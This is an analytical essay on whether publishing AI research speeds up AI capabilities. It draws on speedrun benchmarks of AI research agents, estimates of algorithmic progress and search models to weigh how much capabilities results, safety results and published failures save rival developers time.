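# Does publishing AI research speed up AI capabilities, and do failed ideas count?

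## The claim and the terms it uses

AI researchers usually publish what they find, posting papers on free preprint servers, often with code. Anyone can build on the work, including competitors. Some AI safety researchers think this openness does harm because it helps other people build more powerful systems sooner. A few also worry about publishing safety papers, and even reports of failed experiments.

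Suppose a team has spent three months on a new way of training a language model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. The training penalized confident mistakes, but the new model gave as many false answers as one trained the usual way, and it also hedged on easy questions. The team has notes and code, and must now decide whether to spend another three weeks writing this up or move on.

The team would normally ask only whether anyone wants to read about a method that failed. But one member might object that publishing the write-up would save a rival the three months the team spent on it. A model that admits ignorance is both safer and a better product, so companies with far more staff would like to sell one.

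That objection draws on three claims, which people often run together:

- Publishing capabilities results speeds up capabilities. Someone finds a way to train the same model at half the cost and posts it, and other developers use it.
- Publishing safety results speeds up capabilities too. Someone works out what happens inside a model when it makes up an answer, and a developer uses the finding to build a more reliable assistant.
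- Publishing failures speeds up capabilities as well. The team's three lost months spare somebody else the trip.

The claim that publishing speeds up capabilities is easiest to believe about capabilities papers, harder about safety papers, and hardest about failed ideas. People write capabilities papers to advance capabilities, so it would be odd if the papers did nothing for them. Safety papers would have to help as a by-product, and failed ideas would have to help by showing researchers what to leave out. So a person can accept the claim about capabilities papers and still think that safety papers are harmless. All three versions could also be true with an effect too small to matter, and much of the dispute is about the size of the effect.

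Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, asks researchers to share such work only in private conversation with trusted colleagues. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* defends openness about what models can do, arguing that it helps society handle the risks. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, want the whole field to publish more of its failures, and *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* suggests small grants for safety researchers who write theirs up. Karl and colleagues argue partly that this would make the field more efficient, since people waste money and computing power on things that others have already tried. Someone worried about capabilities would see that efficiency as a drawback.

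### Safety, capabilities and which comes first

*Capabilities research* is work whose aim is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. The method that halves a training bill is an example. *Safety research* is work whose aim is to make AI systems behave as intended and to reduce the harm they could do. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, divide it into four areas:

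- robustness, which helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations;
- monitoring, which helps people spot misuse or hidden functions in a model;
- alignment;
- systemic safety, which deals with risks from the wider setting, such as malicious uses of AI.

*Alignment research* is the part of AI research concerned with what systems aim at. Hendrycks and Mazeika say it addresses hazards such as dishonesty and power-seeking. The team with the failed training method was doing alignment research because it wanted a model that does not bluff.

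Both definitions classify research by its aim and assume nothing about its effects, because those effects are in dispute. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, an essay by a writer in the safety community, argues that most research is dual-use in practice, meaning that it bears on both capabilities and safety, whatever its label.

A *capabilities externality* is an advance in capabilities that safety research produces as a side effect. (Economists use "externality" for an effect on people who had no part in a transaction.) The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the technique to get models to do what people want. OpenAI then used it to turn a program that continued text into an assistant that the public would use. Safety researchers still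 disagree about whether this made more capable systems arrive much sooner.

Most of the field is trying to build better AI, but some people worry that a sufficiently advanced system could do damage so severe that humanity would not recover. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this an existential risk and note that opinions on it range widely. People who take the risk seriously want the safety work to be ready before the dangerous system is. Nate Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that his institute hoped to clear up basic confusions early enough to pass the understanding on before anyone builds artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as broadly competent as a person.

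On this view, only *differential progress* counts, meaning progress in safety relative to progress in capabilities. Suppose a dangerous system is ten years away and the safety work will take ten and a half, so safety arrives six months late. A paper that brings the safety work forward by four months and the dangerous system forward by one month cuts the delay to three months. If the two effects are swapped, the delay grows to nine months. A paper that speeds up both by two months leaves the delay at six months, although both arrive sooner.

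This also means that deciding whether to publish research requires knowing both how much it helps safety and how much it helps capabilities. Only people who share the fear behind this accounting will find it appealing. Someone who expects advanced AI to be mostly beneficial may count the extra speed as a gain in its own right.

The *counterfactual speed-up* of a publication is the time it saves others, measured against when they would have learned the same thing without it. In that example, the team spent three months on its failed method, but a larger rival might have tried the same thing in the autumn and given up after three weeks. The write-up would save that rival at most three weeks. A rival that would never have tried the method would save no time by learning that it fails.

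Parallel discovery also lowers the figure. Karl and colleagues mention GoogLeNet and VGG, two image-recognition networks that two groups developed independently at about the same time. If one group had not published, the field would still have had a somewhat similar design from the other, so crediting either paper with everything later researchers built on it would overstate what it added.

### What counts as a failure

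A *negative result* is a finding that a method did not do what its inventors intended, or did no better than what already existed. Karl and colleagues give a stricter definition for machine learning, in which a negative result occurs when an experiment fails to overturn the field's usual null hypothesis. That hypothesis is the default assumption that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems.

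"Fails to overturn" is a weaker claim than it sounds because it describes the evidence, and thin evidence fails to overturn almost anything. If the team ran its method only twice and the scores varied widely between runs, noise could easily have hidden a real but modest improvement. This is why *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) separates a valuable negative result from a mere absence of improvement. A valuable negative result comes from testing a clearly stated hypothesis under controlled conditions and examining other plausible explanations for the failure.

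Karl and colleagues distinguish two subtypes, and the difference matters for who gains from a report.

A novel-method negative result is a finding that a new method does not beat what people already use. The failure of the team's training method is an example. Nobody depends on a new method yet, so a report of its failure is mainly relevant to people who might have tried the same thing or who can see how to fix it.

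An existing-method negative result shows that an established method is worse than people believed. It may come from a replication or from a study of one particular weakness, and it is relevant to everyone who uses the method. Karl and colleagues give the example of a 1994 paper by Bengio and others on recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. During training, the signal used to correct such a network shrinks as it travels back through the steps, so the network has trouble learning to connect an event with a much earlier one. In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory, a design meant to address that weakness. It was a capabilities advance by any ordinary definition, and it grew out of a careful account of what was wrong with the earlier networks.

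But a report of the same subtype can also help safety work. Karl and colleagues cite the discovery of adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them. It led to research on making networks harder to fool, which Hendrycks and Mazeika would call robustness research. So the subtype is a rough guide to how many people a failure report concerns, but it is little help in judging whether safety or capabilities gains more from the report.

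Karl and colleagues think that papers on the failings of established methods are better regarded and more common than papers on a small team's failed three-month project, which are harder to publish.

A failure report also often leaves open whether the approach could have worked if it had been carried out differently. A *dead end* is an approach that does not work however well people carry it out. Training a network to predict fair coin tosses from earlier tosses is a dead end, because the earlier tosses hold no information about the next one. A *false dead end* is an approach reported as failed that would have worked with another implementation, scale or test. Perhaps the team set its penalty for confident mistakes too high, and a penalty one-tenth as large would have produced the honest model it wanted.

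Real cases can fall in between. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) describes a detector for deepfakes (videos that AI has faked or altered) that at first seemed to do worse than it should. Changing the whole training recipe removed the deficit, so the problem came from the recipe rather than the design. But the component under test, which reads frequency patterns in the image, still brought no detectable gain once the recipes matched, at least in that design.

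Whether a published failure speeds up rivals depends partly on whether it is a real dead end or a false one. An accurate warning about a dead end saves readers time, but a report that wrongly condemns a good approach may lead them to abandon it, which would slow them down. Hendrycks and Mazeika count identifying dead ends among the ways research improves a field's understanding, which holds only if the identification is right.

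A *research agent*, an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little human help, can also use a failure report directly. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which an agent was simulating the interaction of two kinds of wave and its first attempt became unstable. The agent consulted a stored record of earlier failures, changed one component of its set-up as the record prescribed, and rejected two other approaches that the record ruled out. It succeeded within two rounds.

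### How much of a result gets out

People tend to talk about publishing as a yes-or-no matter. In practice the team could release any of several things, each with more detail than the last:

1. The bare fact of success or failure. The team lets it be known that it tried to stop a model from bluffing and did not manage it.
2. The idea. It adds that it tried docking points for confident mistakes.
3. The evidence. It shows the scores, the comparison with ordinary training, the number of runs and the hedging on easy questions.
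4. The full recipe. It gives the model, the data, the size of the penalty and whatever else another group would need to repeat the work.
5. The code. Another group can now repeat the work by running it.

The help a rival gets from a disclosure is not always proportional to its detail. Learning only that a method failed is worth very little, since nobody can avoid a method without knowing which one it was, but learning only that one succeeded may be worth a lot. If the team had announced that its model no longer bluffed, a competitor would have learned that the goal was achievable and could have assigned twenty people to find out how.

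The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a closely related danger an attention hazard. *What are information hazards* explains that someone looking for a way to do harm faces a huge number of avenues, and pointing to the promising ones shortens the search, even if the ideas were never secret. Bostrom's concern there is deliberate harm, but hearing that something worked also shortens a competing developer's search.

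The last items on the list matter more when a method fails. Karl and colleagues want good, accessible code from every empirical paper, especially those reporting negative results, because readers need to be able to rule out a poor implementation. They also ask for an analysis of why the method failed, or at least an informed guess. A team that withholds its code to avoid helping rivals also makes it harder for safety researchers to tell whether the idea is a dead end or the code has a bug.

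Two more terms come from people who think some results should not be released at all. An *exfohazard* is information that its holder can safely know but that does harm if it spreads to others. The word grew out of an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to using "infohazard" for what he called collectively destructive information. The forum index *Information hazards* dates his post to July 2022. He wanted to keep "infohazard" for things the hearer would rather not hear, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. Reading the genetic sequence of smallpox, by contrast, does you no harm, but you might still prefer that nobody had it. A cheap method for training much stronger models would be an exfohazard if the fears about such models are right. Calling a result an exfohazard asserts that it would do harm without showing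 that it would.

*Nondisclosed by default* means that results stay internal unless someone decides to release them. MIRI described its own policy this way in 2018, according to the AI research newsletter Import AI (2018). Under such a rule, the team would need a reason to publish its three months of work. By custom, teams in the field need no permission to publish, and they publish most of their positive results. They usually don't publish failures, because researchers who expect a rejection drop the project and start another. A nondisclosure rule and ordinary academic incentives could therefore both leave the team's work unpublished, but only the rule would make anyone ask whom the results might help.

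## How a published result saves other developers time

Suppose the team's honesty training had worked, and the team had posted a paper showing that the new model bluffs half as often as the old one. A rival developer would not benefit immediately. Someone there would have to notice the paper, the people who allocate the company's computing power would have to believe it, an engineer would have to reproduce the result, and the company would then have to make it work in a model perhaps a thousand times larger. The work could stall at any of these steps.

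### From paper to rival system

Researchers post far more papers than anyone can read, so many results never reach the people who could use them. When a result does reach a rival developer, testing it uses computing time that the developer's own researchers wanted for their ideas. Reproducing the method means turning a description into working code, and small choices matter, such as how heavily to penalize a confident mistake. Even if the code works, a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, or make its training unstable.

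What a paper saves at each step depends on how much the team releases:

| Release | Noticing | Believing | Reproducing | Scaling up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact that it worked | Shows that the goal is reachable | Rests on the team's reputation | Saves very little | Saves nothing |
| The idea | Points to one approach | Still rests on reputation | Ends the search for an approach, but leaves the settings open | Saves nothing |
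| The evidence | Gives people a reason to look closer | Lets readers judge for themselves | Gives a score to aim for | Helps if the team tested several sizes |
| The full recipe | Adds little | Makes a lucky result easier to rule out | Saves most of the trial and error | Gives starting values, which may need to change with size |
| The code | Draws in engineers who skip papers | Lets a rival check by running it | Cuts the work to hours or days | Rarely fits a rival's own systems as it stands |

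### Why an idea alone is worth little

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, thinks most ideas fail because they don't convince people. Responding to Leake's call for silence, he argued that machine learning has so many ideas that people learn to ignore them unless strong experiments or highly respected researchers back them. Knowledge of which ideas are correct is scarce. Gao added that even someone who tries hard to persuade the field will struggle without a record of having been right, because everyone else is busy promoting their own plans.

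On this view, an unknown person could post the idea behind the next big advance and have no effect. Someone has probably already proposed it without much evidence, and few people listened. The same proposal would get much more attention if it were presented in a keynote at a major conference or came with code that beats the best existing system.

Gao's argument is much less reassuring about good papers than about loose talk, because a safety team that runs careful comparisons and reports them honestly supplies reliable test results, which are scarce. The argument also assumes that tests are expensive. If software can test hundreds of ideas in a week, an untested idea from an unknown person becomes more useful to whoever owns the software.

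### What detail is worth to an AI agent

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the same results at different levels of detail and timed them, which would be hard to do with rival companies. The experiment used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on one machine with eight AI chips. By May 2025, contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three and published the code behind each record.

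In each of the benchmark's 19 tasks, an agent received the code for one record and had to match the next. Some agents got no hint, while others got pseudocode (an outline of the changes, halfway between English and code), a prose description, a short mock paper, or a combination. The score was the share of the speed-up that the agent recovered. If the human record had fallen from ten minutes to eight and the agent got down to nine, it scored 50%.

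Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% with pseudocode, and 46% with all three hints and the best of five search methods. It recovered 16% to 26% with prose alone and 12% to 25% with the mock paper alone. So o3-mini recovered about twice as much with an outline of the code as with something resembling a publication. DeepSeek-R1, another of the four models, generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it produced broken code when it tried to write the complicated changes.

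They also made o3-mini build on its own earlier attempts, instead of giving it the human code each time as in the main test. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. A rival working only from descriptions could have the same problem, since each imperfect copy would make the next improvement harder to add. Published code would let the rival start from the original instead.

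These models date from early 2025, and today's are far better, so the percentages are out of date. A stronger model's performance might also drop less when it gets prose instead of pseudocode.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a test of newer agents with access to the competition's public records. The company, which trains AI models and builds tools for doing so, let agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 work for two weeks on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. Contestants may change only the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the network during training) and some related settings.

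In Prime Intellect's experiment, Claude and GPT-5.5 agents made about 10,000 training runs. Claude reduced the number of steps to 2,930 and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, from a human baseline of 2,990. Both relied heavily on human work, and when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither improved on the baseline. Once running, neither agent reliably checked for new public submissions. Claude found one part of its best result only because the company had to restart it.

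Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, tested AI agents without internet access. The agents knew that a better method existed but had to find it themselves, which is close to the situation in the first row of the table. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best of 153 runs across 18 models, cutting the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 and closing 82% of the gap to a human record of 2,600. No run produced a fundamentally new method. The winning ingredients all resembled published ones, which the models could have learned in training, so the agents could still draw on the literature without internet access.

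GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments, reaching 2,950 steps with the public records and 3,234 without them. It is unclear how much of this 284-step saving came from the records, because the May agent, which had them, also had far more time, occasional human help and notes from the other agent.

Public work may even hinder other developers. Prime Intellect suggests that its earlier agents had few new ideas partly because they concentrated on existing submissions, and in trial runs models seemed slightly more creative without access to papers. If so, a publication could save a rival time on one approach but make it less likely to look for a better one. So far, this is an impression from a handful of runs.

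The August runs support Gao more strongly. Almost every model found the same winning ideas. The strong models did better because they tested those ideas better, for instance by repeating an experiment when the result was too close to call.

### A public improvement that reached large models

Most of the progress in the speedrun competition came from using what other people had already made public. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and made training 31 times faster. According to an April 2026 note by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, techniques imported directly from papers and software libraries multiplied training speed by 6.7, adaptations of earlier work by a further 3.0, and ideas invented in the competition by 1.6. One contestant gained 30% by switching to a newly released library. However, the speedrun model is much smaller than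 the models a rival developer cares about.

The most successful invention was Muon, an optimizer that appeared in the third record in autumn 2024. METR notes that it was later used in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, could take the code from the competition but had to work out how to scale it. In February 2025 its researchers reported two changes that Muon needed in order to work well in larger models. Kimi K2, released that July with a trillion parameters, needed a further change to keep its training stable. Moonshot published these changes too, which spared the next developer some of the work.

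Muon is a single case, and an unusually good one. METR warns that many tricks from the speedrun probably won't transfer to large models, and that the public record leaves out failed attempts.

### When only the success is public

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It also showed that results kept improving with more of this training and with more thinking time. It did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

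Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming tests. Anyone could download the model, and DeepSeek described the method and some failed attempts in its paper.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 probably helped competitors by showing that the goal was reachable, roughly what kind of training would reach it, and that more of that training would bring more gains. But DeepSeek was already working toward the same goal. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it had published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1. Moonshot AI presented a similar reasoning model in the same week as R1, which also suggests that several groups were close. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. If that is true, information leaked through the models as well as through the announcement.

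Withholding the training recipe kept DeepSeek from matching o1 for at most about four months. Nobody knows how long DeepSeek would have taken if OpenAI had said nothing about o1, so it's unclear how much time the announcement saved.

### How far one result moves the whole field

A rough estimate of the overall speed-up multiplies two numbers:

**overall speed-up ≈ months saved against independent discovery × share of progress that depended on the result**

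If a publication gives other developers a component six months before they would have found it themselves, and the component is worth 5% of progress, the field gains 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 months, or about nine days.

Parallel discovery, as with GoogLeNet and VGG, lowers the first number, and economists who model AI research account for this overlap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the rate of progress by raising research effort to the power λ, a "stepping-on-toes" parameter. When λ is below 1, parallel efforts partly duplicate each other. If λ were 0.5, doubling the effort would make progress only 41% faster. With that much overlap, withholding a result delays other developers only slightly.

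The best guide to the second number is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined the main improvements to language model training between 2012 and 2023. They measured each improvement by how much computing power, or compute, it saved, so a threefold gain means reaching the same performance with a third of the compute. They swapped components in and out of small models, measured how old and new designs improved with more compute, and extrapolated the results to the scale of 2023 models.

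The gains in their reconstruction multiply to a factor of about 3,360. Replacing long short-term memory networks with the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and nearly all language models now use, contributed a factor of 352. A further factor of 3.7 came from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which corrected the balance between making a model larger and giving it more data. An earlier published rule, based on smaller experiments, had recommended too little data. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6.

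Over roughly the same period, training compute grew about ten-million-fold. If progress means the combined gain from algorithms and compute on a logarithmic scale, Chinchilla accounts for about 5% of it and the transformer for about 24%. The 5% in the example is therefore about the contribution of one of the most influential papers in the field. Most of the individual changes Gundlach and colleagues examined gave gains of less than 1.5x, which is under 2% of the total. A six-month head start on one of those comes to three days at most, while a one-year head start on the transformer would come to almost three months.

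These figures are averages, and real gains come unevenly. Five percent of eleven years' progress is about seven months' worth. If DeepMind had withheld Chinchilla for six months, other developers might have spent that time about seven months behind where they would have been. Once they found the result themselves, they would have caught up with their next big training run. Averaged over the eleven years, that delay comes to nine or ten days. The only lasting loss would be whatever others would have built on the result in the meantime.

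The estimate also assumes that somebody uses the result. If one paper in twenty makes it through all four steps, the expected speed-up from a paper falls from nine days to about half a day when we don't yet know whether it will be used. Adding up the figures for separate papers doesn't give a reliable total either. When Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of changes that should have multiplied to a factor of 21.7, they measured 7.9. A result can also save more time than its individual figure if a lot of other work can't proceed without it.

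Some of the most useful releases may contain no new method. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every combination of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and better recipes to using 3.7 times as much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most progress in software may come from better data. With a public dataset, a rival can skip most of the reproducing step by downloading the data and training on it. Patel and Han caution that large models may gain less from careful filtering, and that the main benefit of better recipes may have been to make very large training runs possible.

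### Whether compute is the real bottleneck

A developer waiting for chips may gain nothing from hearing about an idea early. If compute limits how fast developers progress, even an estimate of nine days saved could be too high.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives this view some support. It compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and attributes differences in their scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning to training compute, techniques shared across the field, the skill of particular developers, and factors specific to each model. Among the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Shared progress improved performance as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have, while the compute used to train the top models grew about 5,000-fold.

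For smaller models, by contrast, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, and shared and proprietary techniques mattered about equally. That would make publication less important to when the most capable system arrives than to how many developers have enough compute to match an older one.

But this method probably underestimates how much published ideas contribute. It assumes that shared progress helps small and large models by the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the older networks grows with compute, from about 8-fold to 29-fold in their experiments. A statistical model that assumes a fixed factor would attribute much of such a gain to compute. Nearly all recent language models are also transformers, so comparing them doesn't reveal the 2017 paper's contribution, even though that paper is part of why using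 5,000 times more compute was worthwhile.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested the bottleneck more directly by estimating the elasticity of substitution between researchers' work and compute, which describes how readily a company swaps one for the other when relative prices change. They had 27 yearly observations from four companies, and two reasonable models gave opposite answers. In the first, the elasticity was 2.58, so good thinking could replace a lot of compute. The second assumed that research needs experiments close to the size of the largest AI models, and its elasticity was about zero, meaning that more thinking without more experiments would achieve nothing. The data are too limited to settle which model is right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats a shortage of compute for experiments as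 a possible bottleneck.

Publication would not be harmless even if the second answer were right. A published result gives the outcome of experiments that somebody else has paid for, so a rival short of compute doesn't have to use it to repeat them.

A published result saves other developers more when the original experiments needed more compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind the original papers. About half would have been possible on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is tiny for a large developer. Rivals could probably have found many of these themselves, so publishing them saved little compute. But Barnett could count only the experiments that the papers reported, so his estimates leave out failed attempts and much of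 the later large-scale testing.

That later testing may take the most compute. Gundlach and colleagues note that an improvement whose benefit grows with scale can look modest in a small model, and some might look harmful there. A developer then has to use a lot of compute to learn which of many unimpressive-looking ideas is the next transformer. That result is the scarce knowledge Gao describes, and a large laboratory gives it away when it publishes a method along with proof that it works at full size. The honesty team tested its method on one small model, so it could show rivals only that the method was worth trying.

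## Why a failed idea can still speed up others

A paper about the honesty team's failed method would give rivals nothing to copy, but it could still save them from spending time trying the method themselves.

How much time that saves depends on how developers search. Computer scientists and economists study this by imagining a treasure hidden in one of many boxes. Fershtman and Rubinstein (1997) suggest in *A Simple Model of Equilibrium in Search Procedures* that the boxes could stand for equally promising routes to solving a problem, where the only way to find the right route is to try them one by one.

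### Five laboratories and a hundred ideas

Suppose there are 100 ideas for stopping a language model from bluffing, and exactly one works. Five labs are looking for it, and each can test one idea a month. Suppose also, for now, that tests always give the right answer.

If each laboratory works alone and goes through the ideas in its own random order, the first success comes after 17.2 months on average. After *t* months, a laboratory has tested *t* of the 100 ideas, so the chance that it has not yet reached the working one is 1 − t/100. The chance that none of the five has reached it is that number to the fifth power. After ten months, for example, it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The search goes on for another month whenever nobody has succeeded yet, so its average length is the sum of these chances:

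**(1 − 0/100)⁵ + (1 − 1/100)⁵ + … + (1 − 99/100)⁵ ≈ 17.2 months**

*Parallel Linear Search with no Coordination for a Randomly Placed Treasure* (Korman and Rodeh, 2016) applies the same reasoning to searchers who can't communicate.

Now suppose the laboratories tell each other what failed and divide up the remaining ideas. Together they test five new ideas a month, so they finish the list in 20 months. The working idea is equally likely to turn up in any of those months, so finding it takes an average of (1 + 20)/2 = 10.5 months.

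The laboratories don't need to divide the ideas among themselves. If they share their failures and then each pick at random from what is left, two of them will sometimes pick the same idea in the same month, but the average only rises to about 11. Matros and Smirnov (2016) analyse a race of this kind, in which two rivals search the unexplored part of an island for treasure and may still choose the same spot. In the five-laboratory example, nearly all the gain comes from knowing what has already failed.

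Sharing failures never cuts the wait by more than half, however many laboratories take part, because laboratories that search in random orders don't overlap much at the start. With two laboratories, the wait would fall from 33.8 months to 25.5, or by a quarter. With five, it falls by 6.7 months, or 39%.

### When everyone would try the same things first

Real researchers read the same papers and often have the same first guess, so they don't pick ideas at random. If all five laboratories went through the list in the same order and at the same pace, they would be no faster than one laboratory.

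| How the five laboratories search | Average months to first success | Tests run by then |
|---|---|---|
| Same order, sharing nothing | 50.5 | 253 |
| Separate random orders, sharing nothing | 17.2 | 86 |
| Sharing failures, then picking at random | about 11 | about 55 |
| Sharing failures and dividing the rest | 10.5 | 53 |

So the possible saving grows from 6.7 months to 40 when the laboratories have the same tastes. Failure reports alone would not produce this saving, because laboratories that try the same ideas at the same time all learn of each failure in the same month anyway. They gain only if they then choose different ideas from one another.

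Some evidence suggests that researchers crowd into the same areas. In *No result, no problem?*, the science writer Philip Ball (2016) describes a study in which Andrey Rzhetsky and colleagues mapped biochemistry papers from 1976 to 2010. Researchers concentrated on well-explored areas, and did so more over time. The AI agents in Prime Intellect's August experiment also mostly arrived at the same ideas.

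Searchers who agree on which boxes look best can avoid some of the overlap without communicating, by choosing partly at random and favouring the best boxes early. Under a limit proved by Korman and Rodeh, five such searchers are at most about 2.1 times as fast as one, by a measure that penalises delay more when the treasure is in a highly ranked box. If they divided the boxes among themselves, they would be five times as fast. If the treasure is in the worst possible place instead of a random one, the limit in *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination* (2015) works out at 1.8.

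Those searchers aren't competing with each other, but Fershtman and Rubinstein show why two rivals can't simply split the list. If one laboratory knows the order in which the other will test its half, it can test each of those ideas a month before its rival does. With 100 ideas, it would win 99% of the time. Each rival therefore has to be unpredictable, and they often test the same bad ideas. If one idea is slightly more promising than the rest, there is even some chance that neither will try it first.

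Published failures most clearly help a laboratory that starts late. Suppose a sixth laboratory joins after the others have published 40 failures. It has 60 ideas left to test, so its expected search takes (1 + 60)/2 = 30.5 months instead of 50.5. The 40 reports save it 20 months on average. That is half a month per report rather than a full month because, in a random order, a failed idea is as likely to come after the working idea as before it, and the laboratory would never have tested the ones that come after.

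If the latecomer would have started with the same 40 ideas, it would have spent 40 months on them and then needed another 30.5. The reports save it all 40 of those months, so each reported failure saves a latecomer twice as much time if it would have tried the same ideas first.

### What else a failure report gives away

In the search model, a failure report crosses one idea off a list. Real reports usually contain more than that:

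- **Why the method failed.** Suppose the honesty team found that its model hedged on easy questions because training penalised every wrong answer equally. A reader might try a penalty that depends on how hard the question is. Karl and colleagues hope for exactly this, that someone will adjust a published failure until it works, as happened when long short-term memory addressed the weakness of earlier networks.
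- **What the authors were aiming at.** A report shows which problem a competent group thought was worth three months. That matters little for a small academic team, but a similar report from a large developer could tell its rivals what it wants to build next.
- **The tools and baselines.** To find out that its method failed, the team needed a set of questions that tempt a model to bluff, a way of scoring the answers, and the scores of an ordinarily trained model. A rival with a completely different idea could use all of these the next day.

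The tools may well be the most useful part. They save time even for people who would never have tried the failed method, and they remain useful if the method later turns out to work. Safety researchers need them as much as product teams do.

### What one failure is worth

The time that others save by skipping a failed idea is roughly:

**value of a disclosed failure ≈ chance that others would have tried the idea × cost of trying it × chance that the report is right and believed**

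For the latecomer with a random order, this is ½ × 1 month × 1, or half a month for each failure. For the latecomer who would have started with the same 40 ideas, the first factor is 1, so the result is a full month for each failure. Any help from explanations or tools is additional.

In the honesty team's case, suppose there is a 30% chance that a large rival would have tried the method and given up after three weeks, and a 50% chance that the report is right and the rival believes it. The expected saving is 0.3 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.45 weeks, or about three days of one group's work, which would hardly change the date of the company's next model. Writing the report takes the team three weeks, so about seven such rivals would have to read it before the field as a whole saved any time.

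The value can also be close to zero, for several reasons.

**Nobody would have tried the idea.** Karl and colleagues think there is usually little point in publishing a failure that everyone could have predicted. They want reviewers to favour surprising failures, where people had good reason to expect success. Rivals are also most likely to try those ideas, so a reviewer who follows this advice will tend to pick the reports that save competitors the most time.

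**Ruling out one idea saves little time when there are many.** With 100 ideas, ruling one out removes 1% of the search. If there are 10,000 ideas and a laboratory can run only 50 tests, the chance that it would have tried any particular idea is 0.5%. If each test takes a month, a report that one idea failed saves the laboratory less than four hours on average. An explanation of the failure can save far more time. If the team could show that no penalty on confident answers will work, it would rule out hundreds of ideas at once.

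**The failure holds only for one recipe or scale.** The team tested one penalty on one small model, so a rival can still think a different penalty or a larger model would have worked. Physicists have the same problem. In Ball's article, Andrew Murray of the University of Manchester says a true null result is very hard to establish, because the experimenters may have measured the wrong thing, or noise or broken equipment may have hidden the effect. Another physicist, Alexander Lvovsky, thinks a journal of null results should require authors to show that they failed for substantial reasons, not for lack of skill.

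Karl and colleagues reply that positive results have the same problem, since a method may beat others only because its authors tuned it well or picked convenient data. That is a fair point about individual papers, but it is much harder to show that an idea is dead than to show that it works. A success needs only one working recipe, which anyone with the code can check, while a report that an idea is dead has to cover every recipe a reader might reasonably try.

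### When the report is wrong

Wrongly ruling out an idea can delay other people, as when a mistaken measurement turned German physicists away from graphite during the Second World War. The search model gives some idea of how serious the delay can be.

Suppose the latecomer's list of 40 failures includes the idea that works. The latecomer spends 60 months testing the other 60 ideas, then an average of 20.5 months finding the right one among the 40. The total is 80.5 months, compared with 50.5 without a list. But if the chance of such a mistake is only 10%, the average is 0.9 × 30.5 + 0.1 × 80.5 = 35.5 months, so the list still saves 15 months. It stops being useful only when the chance of a mistake reaches 40%, which is the chance that 40 ideas picked at random would include the one that works.

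This is reassuring only if the latecomer goes back. A laboratory that gives up after 60 failures, or runs out of money, will never find the answer.

Sharing results also removes the safeguard of repeated testing. Suppose each test of the working idea has a 20% chance of wrongly showing that it fails, perhaps because of a bug. If five laboratories test it separately and keep their results to themselves, the chance that all five miss it is one in 3,125. When laboratories share results, they test it only once, so the chance that they all abandon it is one in five.

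If the laboratories start the list again whenever they reach the end, sharing is still faster, taking 15.5 months on average, compared with 21.3 without sharing. If nobody returns to a reported failure, one in five shared searches finds nothing. The one in 3,125 chance that all five laboratories miss the idea is optimistic, because it holds only if their mistakes are independent. If all five used models that were too small, they would all miss it.

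The honesty method would also have made models safer, and safety researchers who read the same report would give up on it too. That would be a loss even for someone who wants capabilities to advance more slowly and might not mind if a rival abandons a good approach.

### Why competing firms hide their dead ends

*To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) points out that in many competitive searches, successes are public while failures stay private. Often this is because nobody bothers to write up a failure. The economists Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, show that competing firms may also have a reason to keep their failures secret.

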